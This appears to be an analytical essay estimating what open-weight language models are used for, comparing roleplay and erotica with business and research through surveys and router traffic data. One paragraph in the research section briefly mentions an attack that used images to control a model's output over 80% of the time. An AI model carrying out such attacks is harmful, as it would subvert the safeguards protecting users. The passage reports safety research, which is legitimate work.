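The case is much stronger for roleplay in general than for sexual writing. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined 2,468 character descriptions and Reddit posts by Character.AI users, and identified two main uses: intimate or romantic roleplay, and exploring stories in fictional settings. Roleplay can include both pirate adventures and sex scenes, so its 52% share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter does not show how much of that use is erotica.

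Fabes had three language models sort 5,504 Reddit posts about AI companions. Among the 970 that were mainly about the poster's own relationship with a bot, companionship and romance each accounted for about 46%, and sexual content for 8%. The 8% probably understates how much sexual content people create in private. Fabes searched for posts with phrases such as "soulmate" and "bond with", gave each post a single main topic, and had a separate category for storytelling and roleplay that could have included some of the erotica. He also excluded the forum for Janitor AI, one of the services best known for explicit roleplay, because it was an official company forum. People may also be shy about describing their sex scenes in public.

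Character.AI is the best example of roleplay without pornography, which it forbids. It now relies on open models and has far more users than anyone has documented for the uncensored services. Its audience may have shrunk since the 20 million figure, because the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. But even a much smaller Character.AI would be a major user of open-weight models.

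### Whether the visible communities are typical

Goedecke's "50%" describes small online communities, where roleplayers would be conspicuous because they need somewhere to swap characters, compare models and complain about filters. A bank that runs an open model to sort its mail has no reason to join. But some people who use models for sexual content will never post about it, so these communities could also underrepresent them.

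*Open AI in the Wild* comes closest to testing his remark but can't settle it. The researchers closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments from heavily discussed threads about openness, adoption and development. That method is good for finding out why people like open models, but it can't show what share of the members hold each view. r/LocalLLaMA is also not a small community, with 61,408 different commenters over the study period.

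The numbers from the services themselves are more reliable, but small. NovelAI had 10,000 subscribers in 2021, and Chub's revenue implies at most about 17,000. Free and local users would add to these totals, perhaps by a lot. These figures show that filters created a lasting market for open models. Showing that it is the main market would require comparing it with the number of people who use open models for other things, which neither Goedecke nor the founders attempted.

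### Who made the models in the first place

Roleplay services depended on models that others had created out of research interest. EleutherAI, which made GPT-J, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to see how far they could get in training large models. PygmalionAI adapted GPT-J after its release. Meta first gave Llama to researchers, and hobbyists got it through a leak in March 2023. Chub later adapted Llama 2.

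NovelAI trained two models from scratch in 2023, Clio and Kayra, the larger with 13 billion weights, but then went back to adapting other developers' models. According to NovelAI's *Models*, it based Erato on Llama 3 in September 2024, and its largest model, Xialong, is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.6, a Chinese model with 355 billion weights. Training a model that large for storytelling alone would probably cost more than NovelAI's subscribers could pay for. GLM-4.6 has a wider market because it can also run agents.

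## The case that open models are mainly tools for work and research

NovelAI can build on a model as large as GLM-4.6 because that model has other customers. People who see open models mainly as tools for work think those other customers account for most of the demand, even though few such customers discuss their models online. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growth of open models to control, privacy, security, the freedom to modify them, and lower cost for a given level of performance. Roleplayers want many of the same things, but these advantages also explain why an organisation might accept the extra trouble of using an open model.

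### Why organisations choose open weights

Price is the simplest reason, and it matters most for heavy, repetitive jobs. In September 2026, open models cost companies about 13 cents per million tokens on average and closed models about 70 cents, according to estimates by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that 岳 reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). A company whose staff ask 3,000 short questions a day might use 90 million tokens a month and would pay about 12 dollars instead of 63, a difference it would hardly notice. A company that uses 10 billion tokens a month would pay 1,300 dollars instead of 7,000, and one that runs agents all day can use far more tokens than that.

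The price per token leaves out the staff and hardware a company needs to run the model itself. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at very large companies, who reported that the total costs of open and closed models were converging.

Privacy matters most to organisations that handle other people's confidential information. An open model gives them that privacy only if they run it on servers they control, rather than rent it from a host. Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open models were more popular in highly regulated industries, though "far from the norm" in companies generally. Large companies, however, have become more relaxed about sending data to outsiders. About 80% of those that Wang and colleagues surveyed were comfortable getting models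 directly from the AI labs, up from about 40% in March 2024, and some gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models.

Some jobs need a model that nobody sells. GitHub's *Open source AI is already finding its way into production* describes a company whose monitoring software had its own query language. The company wanted customers to type questions in plain English, but general models had seen few examples of the language. A consultant, Hamel Husain, fine-tuned a Mistral model to translate the questions into queries, which also let the company keep control of the data. But only 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% the year before, and 91% of those relied on outside partners, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another account of Menlo's figures.

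An open model also protects its users from decisions by a supplier or a government. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for about 20 days after an American export-control order, as Shrivastava reported in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026). A company with its own copy of an open model could have kept working. An executive at the software firm SmartBear gave Kulp a different reason for independence, the risk that an AI lab would launch a competing product.

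This independence is limited, because a company can keep an old model forever but depends on others to make a better one. Meta's Llama was the open model American companies used most in 2025. After Llama 4 disappointed them and Meta released no successor that year, companies' use of open models fell. By September 2026, Llama accounted for 7% of American companies' spending on open models and Moonshot's Kimi for 61%.

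### What developers report

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs an annual survey. In 2026 it asked whether people used AI tools or agents at work and had them choose from a list of tool types, such as coding assistants or chat tools, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*. A programmer who runs Qwen on a laptop and one who subscribes to ChatGPT could both tick "chat tools", so the answers don't show how many people use local models. The survey had between 26,004 and 67,237 respondents in the years up to 2025, but Our World in Data warns that the sample may not represent developers worldwide.

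Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a long-standing supporter of open-source software, had the research firm SlashData survey 1,494 developers around the world about open models in May 2026. All of them were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

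The order changes for finished products, where closed models are slightly more common. Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in a product or system that people rely on, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Multiplying these figures by the share of developers who used each kind shows that about 40% of the whole sample had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one. Open models are still clearly a normal tool for these developers.

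Large companies were much more likely than small ones to get closed models into production (73% against 54%), but only slightly more likely to do so with open models (57% against 53%). SlashData concludes that a lack of money or expertise can't be the main obstacle, since large companies have more of both. It blames the immaturity of the software used to host and update open models. That may be right, but large companies are also more wary of Chinese models, and the survey results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

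Among developers who chose open models, 30% said in the survey that lower cost was their main reason and 28% said privacy, according to Shrivastava. A SlashData researcher told Mozilla that buyers were prioritizing licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that developers' most common complaints also involved cost and privacy, with 27% citing the cost of infrastructure or computing and 26% citing concerns about security, privacy or compliance. Although the weights are free, developers still have to pay for computing, and the security of a private server depends on the people who maintain it. Only 17% complained that open models performed too poorly.

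Mozilla also found that developers used open models for an average of 5.1 purposes and closed models for 4.6. This is evidence of variety, though it doesn't measure how much they used the models for each purpose.

### What companies report

Companies give very different answers depending on the question. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* draws on a survey run with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The survey covered open-source AI tools as well as models. The result in the table comes from a companion post, McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*. GitHub asked about "open source AI models" without specifying language models, so a company that had once tried an image classifier could say yes. The consultancy Capgemini asked executives what they expected to happen, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect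 More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026).

| Source | Who ran or paid for the survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | GitHub, which offers access to open and closed models | 2,000 people on company software teams in four countries | Nearly all had tried an open model of some kind |
| McKinsey | McKinsey and two foundations | Over 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries | 60% of decision-makers reported lower implementation costs |
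| Wang and colleagues | Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Over a third preferred closed models |
| 岳 | Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic and OpenRouter | About 400 American company decision-makers | Open models had 19% of tokens and 4% of spending |
| EconoTimes | Capgemini | 259 executives | 58% expected to use open models more |

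A company can try an open model and then hardly use it. Menlo Ventures (2025) quotes a respondent whose firm built its first prototypes with Llama and DeepSeek, then moved all its production work to closed models because the open ones couldn't keep up. GitHub's survey would count that firm as having experimented with open models, while Menlo's would count none of its workload as open. Surveys of how much companies use each model are therefore better evidence than surveys of whether they have ever tried one.

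Menlo put open models at 19% of companies' AI workloads in late 2024 and 13% in July 2025, when it surveyed 150 technical leaders at large companies and startups. For its next annual report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers and put the share at 11%. By September 2026 the share was back at 19%.

Both the samples and the unit changed between these surveys, so the exact size of the fall and recovery is uncertain. Tully and colleagues described their market shares as estimates of dollars spent, while the 2026 report gives open models 11% of tokens and 6% of spending for September 2025. The latest figures are at least consistent with each other. If open models process 19% of tokens at 13 cents per million, and closed models process the other 81% at 70 cents per million, open models account for about 4% of spending.

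Menlo reported that use of open models had grown faster than use of closed ones, even though its stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to play down open models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) also reports rapid growth, with open models' share of companies' tokens on Databricks, a data platform, rising from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November.

A large share of tokens can come from a small number of companies. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open models processed 29% of tokens in June 2026 on Vercel's AI Gateway, a router for software developers, but only about one in eight enterprise customers used them in production.

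Many respondents may also not know whether they use open models. In September 2026, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed people at organisations with at least 100 employees, and consultants who serve them. Of the enterprises that answered the question, 27% didn't know, or couldn't say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight. Surveys could underestimate the use of open models because companies buy applications without asking which models they contain. They could also overestimate it if respondents assume that any cheap model is open.

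### Research that needs the weights

Researchers have a stronger case for needing open models than most businesses do, because they can't do some of their work with closed models at any price. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) set out to document this work for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

They chose eight families of open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, mostly for their popularity and benchmark results. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They discarded papers that only mentioned a model. They also discarded papers that only prompted one, typing in text and studying the output, because anyone can do that with a closed model. In the remaining papers, they looked for passages describing exactly what the researchers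 had done to the model.

Of about 550 papers, 258 needed access to weights, or 242 without duplicates. These papers date from 2019 to 2024, and Miller and colleagues sorted the uses into seven kinds.

| Use | Share of papers | What researchers did, with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Trained a model for a particular task. A group at Ohio State University taught open models chemistry, and one then beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks. |
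| Examination | 27% | Studied a model's internal workings. One group traced how its layers build up a prediction of the next word. |
| Compression | 27% | Made a model smaller or less precise so that it needs less computing power. Nvidia researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion. |
| Modification | 16% | Changed a model in some other way. One group rewrote part of GPT-2's arithmetic so that it ran faster on long texts. |
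| Continued pretraining | 8% | Gave a model more general training on a large body of text. One group did this with GPT-2 in Spanish. |
| Combination | 8% | Joined models or parts of models. Researchers at Cairo University linked an image model to a language model to draft reports on chest X-rays. |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Measured how a model runs on particular machines, such as a phone. |

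The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Fine-tuning was usually a way to add knowledge, and 86% of the papers that used it trained the model on new data.

Miller and colleagues also looked at papers that used closed models. All 129 they found that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 involved prompting. A separate search found eight in which researchers had fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. By default, that service limited training data to 512 megabytes, which OpenAI had cut from one gigabyte during the study. Customers could change a few settings but could not look inside the model. Developers of closed models also retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

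Some of this work is directly relevant to safety. Researchers in Singapore found layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were important to their refusals, and edited those layers to make the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. Another group used its access to a model's internals to design images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time. The first group needed the weights to make its edits, and the second would have found its attack much harder to develop without them.

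Universities contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to 50%, with many involving both. Academics are the most likely to publish, so the figures are weak evidence of how much research companies do in private.

The study is good evidence that open weights make some research possible, and Miller and colleagues don't claim more. They selected papers that needed weights, so the sample can't show what share of research needs them, let alone what share of all open-model use is research. Each paper counts once, whether it involved running a model for an hour or a year. The counts also leave out how research helps other users. Academics often publish the tools and smaller models they create, so someone who runs a compressed model at home for roleplay benefits from this kind of research.

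### Small models that routers do not see

The router figures may also miss some work because they understate the use of small models, as Mozilla.ai points out in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. Models with fewer than 15 billion weights were losing share of OpenRouter's traffic, but someone who switches from renting a small model to running it on a laptop no longer appears in those figures, even if they use it just as much.

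Mozilla.ai considers it "highly probable" that people widely use small models for routine jobs, but gives no usage figures. Unobserved local use can't be assumed to be work, because it could also be erotica, which people have an even stronger reason to keep off a company's servers.

Routine jobs also use few tokens. Suppose 1,000 office workers each have a small model summarise 40 emails a day, at 500 tokens per email. Together they use 20 million tokens a day, as many as a coding agent uses in 400 steps of 50,000 tokens each. If Mozilla.ai is right, counting these users would greatly increase the known number of people who use open models for work but barely change the token totals.

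Examples show that small offline models can be useful, but they don't show how common such use is. Mozilla's report describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. But this model recognises images, while most disputes about open-weight language models concern text.

### Work, play and who answers

The company surveys compare open models with closed ones at work, but none compares work with recreational use. Even if every company surveyed used open models, a larger number of people could be using them for roleplay. An engineer who adds an open model to a companion app also belongs in SlashData's sample as a professional user, though the app's customers may use the model only for romance. Counting companies that build with open models therefore can't show how much of the resulting use is for business.

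Surveying individuals may not solve this problem, because people tend to under-report sexual behaviour, particularly if they fear being identified. A survey sent through an employer is unlikely to get frank answers. An anonymous forum poll may get more honest ones, but only from people who happen to see it and care about the subject. Nearly everyone who answers a poll on a roleplay forum will say they do roleplay. Even on r/LocalLLaMA, which has a broader membership, a question about roleplay would probably attract roleplayers.

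Suppose that 20% of a forum's members use local models mainly for roleplay, and that they are three times as likely as other members to answer a poll about how they use the models. They would make up 43% of the respondents. If half of them chose a more respectable answer, such as "writing", the poll would show 21%, which is almost correct, but only because the two invented errors nearly cancel out. In a real poll nobody knows the size of either error, and collecting more answers in the same way wouldn't help, because the new respondents would have the same biases.

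## What the traffic of hosting services shows

Hosting services count the tokens they process, so their records include uses that people might not admit to in a survey, such as writing erotica. The fullest published analysis of such records, a December 2025 study of OpenRouter by Aubakirova and colleagues, found that roleplay made up over half of open-model use. Three of its five authors worked for OpenRouter and two for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Within a year of its publication, agents were using most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so the study describes an earlier period.

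### How the study sorted requests

The study combines two sets of data. The larger one covers billions of requests totaling more than 100 trillion tokens, and the analysis concentrates on the 13 months to November 2025. Each record includes the time, the model, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the model called a tool such as a web search. Because the records contain no text from prompts or responses, they can be used to measure open models' share of tokens, which rose to about a third by late 2025, but not to determine what people wanted from the models.

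The data on topics come from a much smaller sample. OpenRouter gives a discount to customers who let it analyse their prompts, and it ran about 0.25% of all prompts through a Google service that sorts text by subject. The service used at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returned one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "Games/Roleplaying Games", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The analysis excluded labels that scored below 0.5. The researchers, who never saw the prompts, merged the remaining labels into broad categories. Their "roleplay" category included roleplaying games, adult content and some kinds of creative dialogue. Prompts that fit no category went into "others", which most of the analyses leave out.

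OpenRouter only began labelling topics consistently in May 2025. The roleplay figure therefore describes about seven months of sampled prompts, not 100 trillion tokens.

A thousand characters of English is about 250 tokens. By late 2025 the average prompt on OpenRouter had over 6,000 tokens, and coding prompts often had more than 20,000. So the classifier read about 4% of an average prompt and about 1% of a long coding one. The part it read was also unusual, because in many apps a prompt opens with the developer's instructions, and in roleplay software it often opens with a description of the character. The software sends that opening again with every new message, so a wrong label at the start of a conversation is likely to recur until the end.

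The discount also affects whose prompts enter the sample. Hospitals and banks have good reason to refuse it, while hobbyists paying their own bills may welcome the saving, which would make roleplay look more common than it is. But people who write things they would be ashamed to share also have a reason to refuse, which would make sexual roleplay look rarer than it is. Nobody has published a comparison of customers who accept the discount with those who don't, so the net effect is unknown.

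### What open models carried in 2025

By this method, roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open models processed, and programming made up 15 to 20%. Translation, general questions and education had smaller shares. Across open and closed models combined, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late 2025, mostly on closed models.

The average for open models hides large differences between makers.

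| Maker | Largest uses, as a share of that maker's tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Programming and technology, over 80% |
| xAI (Grok) | Programming, often over 80% until late November |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, about 29% each by late 2025 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Programming, 40 to 60% |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two thirds |

Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese makers of open models, but people use Qwen's models more like Claude than like DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the study period and Qwen's 5.6 trillion, so DeepSeek's customers had much more influence on the average. The mix of uses for a maker's models can also change quickly. Roleplay and general use of xAI's models rose in late November, at about the time that some consumer apps began offering one of them free. How people use a model seems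 to depend on its price and the app that offers it, as well as on the model itself.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models appeal to roleplayers because they have fewer content filters. Filters can't be the whole explanation, because closed models had them in May 2025 too and still handled about 70% of roleplay tokens in the same study's data. By the end of October their share had fallen to 42%, while open models from outside China had 43%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese open models. The price and quality of the new open models probably contributed to such a fast change.

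Open models processed about a third of the router's tokens, and 52% of that third was roleplay, which is about 17% of all tokens. If that was 58% of all roleplay, then roleplay on open and closed models together made up roughly 30% of the router's tokens.

### Checking the figures for Chinese models

The study's figures for Chinese open models are inconsistent. The main text says roleplay accounts for about 33% of their tokens and programming and technology together for 39%, which it wrongly calls a majority. The caption to the same chart says programming and technology make up a larger share of Chinese use than of open-model use overall, but the figures it gives, "33% compared to 38%", would make that share smaller. The main text gives 33% for roleplay, so the caption may mix up the two categories.

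The text and the caption also conflict over which models handled the roleplay. The shares in the text imply that open models from outside China handled 43% of it and Chinese open models 15%, whereas the caption describes an even split.

The arithmetic supports the text. Over the year, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of the router's tokens and other open models 13.7%. If a third of the Chinese tokens were roleplay, about 70% of the others must have been roleplay for the share across all open models to reach the study's headline figure of 52%. Non-Chinese models would then have served more than twice as much roleplay as Chinese ones. If the two groups had served equal amounts of roleplay, it would have made up about a third of all open-model tokens, far below 52%.

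Yet the 33% is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's profile. DeepSeek accounted for about 60% of the tokens of the Chinese makers in the study's top ten. If two thirds of its tokens were for roleplay and chat, they alone would make up 40% of the Chinese total. Some of that was probably casual chat, not roleplay. DeepSeek's share of the Chinese total also fell during the year, so both figures could be right for different months. The 33% is therefore best treated as approximate.

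### How much of the roleplay was sexual

Within the roleplay category, nearly 60% of tokens were labeled as roleplaying games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content. These figures cover open and closed models together. If open models had the same split, adult content made up about 8% of their tokens (15.4% of 52%), roughly half of programming's share.

Open models may well have handled more than their share of the adult content, since most closed models refuse explicit scenes. Open models handled 58% of roleplay in late October. If every token labeled adult had gone to them, adult content would have been 27% of their roleplay (15.4 divided by 58) and about 14% of all their tokens. In May, when they handled only 30% of roleplay, the same assumption gives about 27% of all their tokens. These are extreme cases, because people did get closed models to write sex scenes, but they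 show how much the estimates depend on assuming an equal split.

The 8% figure also depends on which version of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues describes its categories correctly. The PDF puts Google's adult label inside roleplay, while the web version lists "Adult" as a separate category. If the web version is correct, the 52% excludes adult content, so the 8% can't be calculated from it. The PDF is at least consistent with its own definitions, because its breakdown of roleplay includes an adult share.

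The label could easily have missed sexual stories. A character description might introduce a sarcastic knight who guards a mountain pass. If the knight and the user go to bed together forty messages later, the classifier still sees only the knight and the pass, and labels the prompt as a game. A description that is openly sexual but full of dragons might get the same label. The leaked AI Dungeon stories give an idea of how large the gap could be. Players had typed explicit words in about 31% of them. If 31% of the roleplay tokens on OpenRouter were sexual, the share of open-model tokens would be about 16%, twice the first estimate. (That is only a rough guide, because one explicit word was enough to count a whole AI Dungeon story.)

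The classifier could also err in the other direction. An app's opening instructions might mention sexual content only to forbid it, and the classifier could apply the adult label anyway. The label also doesn't distinguish lawful erotica from sexual content about children, so the 8% may include both.

Sexual content could have made up half of open-model tokens only if the 8% figure were more than six times too low and almost every roleplay conversation were sexual. The traffic data therefore support Goedecke's view that demand for roleplay is large, but not the idea that people used open models mainly for pornography. They do not test his narrower claim about why people fine-tune small models.

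### Why the 52% may be too high

Developers often begin a prompt by giving the model a role, such as "act as an experienced tax lawyer", though the rest may be an ordinary question about depreciation. A classifier that reads only the opening could mistake this for roleplay, and could repeat the mistake thousands of times if the developer uses the same opening in every request. The study gives no error rate for the labels, so nobody outside OpenRouter can tell how often this happened.

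About 80% of tokens in the study's science category were labeled as machine learning and AI, which suggests that the classifier was sensitive to such openings. Many apps begin by telling the model that it is an AI assistant, and a program that sorts text by topic could classify that sentence as a discussion of AI. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude instead that people who ask about science mostly ask about AI, which may be true of a router popular with programmers. Science also fell from more than half of OpenAI's tokens to under 15% within the year. A few large apps moving elsewhere or rewriting their instructions would explain this better than a sudden loss of interest in science.

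Leaving out the "others" category raises every remaining share. If a quarter of open-model tokens had no clear label and contained no roleplay, roleplay would have been 39% of the total, not 52%. If the unlabelled prompts were mostly stories that the classifier failed to recognise, the true share would be above 52%. It seems more likely that they were mixed, since short instructions, tables and fragments of data are all hard to assign to a subject.

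OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. In late 2025 it processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion in October, according to Aubakirova and colleagues' summary of the study. OpenRouter's chief operating officer later put its traffic at roughly 1% of the world's total in an interview in SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. Programmers who subscribe to a coding assistant usually send their requests straight to its maker, and so do large companies with their own contracts. Roleplayers, by contrast, benefit from a router because one account lets them connect a program such as SillyTavern to hundreds of models. That probably makes roleplay more common on OpenRouter than elsewhere, though Character.AI and other big roleplay services can run models without a router, and their traffic is missing too.

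### Agents overtake people in 2026

OpenRouter has since begun to separate agents from people. Each month it classifies every API key, the password that an app or a customer uses to send requests, as agentic, human or mixed. The classification is based on how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly requests follow one another, as OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) explains. On 6 February 2026, agentic keys used more tokens than human ones for the first time. By August they were using nearly five times as many, according to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*, and in the last week of September about seven times as many.

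In October, agentic keys accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The earlier figure casts doubt on the claim by Aubakirova and colleagues in December 2025 that the typical request was already part of an agent's loop. They had relied on indirect signs, such as longer prompts and more use of tools, while the newer labels classify most of that traffic under human or mixed keys.

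The percentages make the labels look more precise than they are. A companion app may serve thousands of people through one key, so its requests arrive in quick succession, and its conversations may run to hundreds of turns. OpenRouter associates both patterns with agents. If the app also uses a tool to look up what a character remembers, OpenRouter could place it in the agentic or mixed group. The 76% probably consists mostly of coding and office agents, but it may include some roleplay.

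Most of an agent's tokens are also repeats, because each step resends the earlier text. Hosts keep the processed form of this text in a cache and charge much less to reuse it. In September, cached text made up just under 90% of agentic tokens. The models' output, including their reasoning, made up only about 1%, compared with about 12% for human keys.

In late September, there were about 700 tokens on agentic keys for every 100 on human keys. But the models wrote only about 7 of those 700 tokens, compared with about 12 of the 100, so human use was still ahead when measured by the text models produced.

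Spending is a third way to compare agents with people, and it shows a smaller gap than token counts do. OpenRouter calculates that a million agentic tokens on Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, cost about 51 cents, because cached text is a tenth of the price of new input. If 12% of a person's tokens are output, 55% are new input and the rest are cached, a million of them would cost about $2.37 on the same model. At seven times the volume, agents would then cost only about one and a half times as much as people.

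### Open models' share on two routers

Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that open models had settled at roughly 30% of OpenRouter's tokens, but by mid-2026 open models had 69.1% of the tokens that the venture investor Tunguz could assign to a named open or closed model.

Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, has seen a similar change on AI Gateway, its router for software developers. The table combines the monthly figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* with the August figures reported in Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

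| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Kitson gives 13% for April and Vercel earlier gave 11%, but the difference is too small to affect the trend. In mid-October, the German technology news site heise online (2026) reported that the share of tokens had since passed 70%.

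The August figures imply that a token on a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one on an open model. Anthropic alone received 64% of all spending on the gateway that month. Customers seem to use open models for high-volume, repetitive work and pay more for closed models where mistakes would be more serious. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that businesses had been slower than developers to adopt open models "until now". The token share alone can't establish that this has changed, since a few heavy users can account for much of it.

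Vercel also publishes what the traffic is for. In the first edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers April, the largest use across open and closed models was personal assistants. Vercel gives the shares of tokens and cost for the main kinds of work:

| Use in April 2026 | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | 40% | 20% |
| Coding agents | 20% | 22% |
| Back-office agents | 15% | 6% |
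| App generation | 11% | 7% |
| Education | 6% | 7% |

Most of this is clearly work, as expected from a service that sells to software developers. The largest category is harder to interpret because it includes assistants that book flights but might also include ones that remember a user's birthday and chat every evening. DeepSeek went from under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to second place in July, and Vercel attributes the gains to personal assistants and other consumer-facing work. DeepSeek's models were therefore still popular in consumer apps, though this doesn't show whether those apps offered romance, practical help or both.

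Figures like these go out of date quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that most traffic on Vercel's gateway was running on models less than two months old. Newer models have mostly replaced the DeepSeek and Qwen models in the 2025 profiles, and they may have different customers.

### What happened to roleplay

OpenRouter has not published a newer roleplay share comparable to the 52%. OpenRouter says its rankings page lists the leading models for each task by their share of spending on that task. These rankings can show which model roleplayers spend the most on, but not how much of OpenRouter's traffic is roleplay.

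Token counts still show that roleplay no longer makes up 52% of open-model use. Suppose open models had only half of OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens in October, well below their share in mid-2026. Roleplay would have needed about 205 trillion tokens to make up 52% of that. All the human and mixed keys together used about 190 trillion, which would be too few even if every token had been roleplay on an open model. The old share could only have survived if a lot of roleplay was passing through agentic keys. Some companion apps may use such keys, but hardly on the scale required.

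People probably used more tokens in October than in January, even though their share of the total fell. October's total was nearly 25 times January's, which puts January at about 32 trillion tokens. The 190 trillion on human and mixed keys in October is about six times everything the router processed in January, including agent traffic. Some of the mixed keys will have run agents part of the time. But if agentic keys still used seven times as many tokens as human ones, the human keys alone used about 86 trillion, nearly three times January's total.

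If roleplay still made up 30% of the router's traffic in January, the rough estimate for late 2025, it accounted for about 9.5 trillion tokens. If it made up only a tenth of the tokens on human and mixed keys in October, it accounted for 19 trillion. Its volume would then have doubled while its share of all traffic fell from 30% to 2.4%. Its volume would have shrunk only if roleplay made up less than 5% of the tokens on those keys, or 1.2% of all the router's tokens, again leaving aside any roleplay on agentic keys.

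This makes growth in roleplay plausible but doesn't prove it. People who ask a chatbot about their code also use human keys, and they could account for most of the increase. The number of tokens could also double without the number of people doubling, because prices have fallen so far that roleplayers can afford to have a model reread much more of a long story at each turn. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November, while spending grew 7.6-fold. Someone whose monthly budget stayed the same could have bought about six times as many tokens at the average price.

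A speaker from another host, a company with about 3,700 open models, estimated in a talk that creative and companion use makes up 30 to 40% of its non-coding requests. If half of the company's requests were for coding, that would be 15 to 20% of the total. A spoken estimate is weaker evidence than a published count, and a catalogue of that size probably includes many models fine-tuned for fiction, which would attract people who want them. "Creative" use also includes advertising copy and wedding speeches. But agents distort this estimate less than they distort token counts, because it counts an agent's 50,000-token step the same as a single line of dialogue and leaves out coding agents, the largest group. By this measure, roleplay and similar uses are still among the main things people ask of open models, even though they now account for a small share of tokens.

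## What logged and leaked conversations contain

OpenRouter's classifier used only the opening of each prompt, and nobody outside the company can check its labels. Several research groups have published whole conversations, either with the users' consent or after the users posted them online. Anyone can read these and count how many are sexual. The two best-known collections began in 2023, and one has no conversations with open models.

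### Open models in a public arena

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations that people had with 25 models, most of them open, between April and August 2023. The conversations came from the website that ran Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site was free and needed no account, and visitors agreed to publication when they accepted its terms of use. Nearly half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model that the site offered by default.

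To find the topics, the researchers took prompts from 100,000 English conversations and had a program group similar ones into 20 clusters. GPT-4 then summarised the 100 most typical prompts in each cluster. Most prompts were about software, and three clusters covered unsafe topics. The method dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, so it probably undercounts roleplay, which often opens with a long character description and continues with short lines of dialogue.

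OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for several kinds of unsafe content, flagged 5.4% of the million conversations, and 3.4% for sexual content in particular. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations the tool missed, so the true shares are probably higher. They also broke the flags down by model.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a reply flagged as sexual |
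|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B (open) | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Alpaca-13B (open) | 62,469 | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Vicuna-33B (open) | 31,111 | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat (open) | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude 2 (closed) | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

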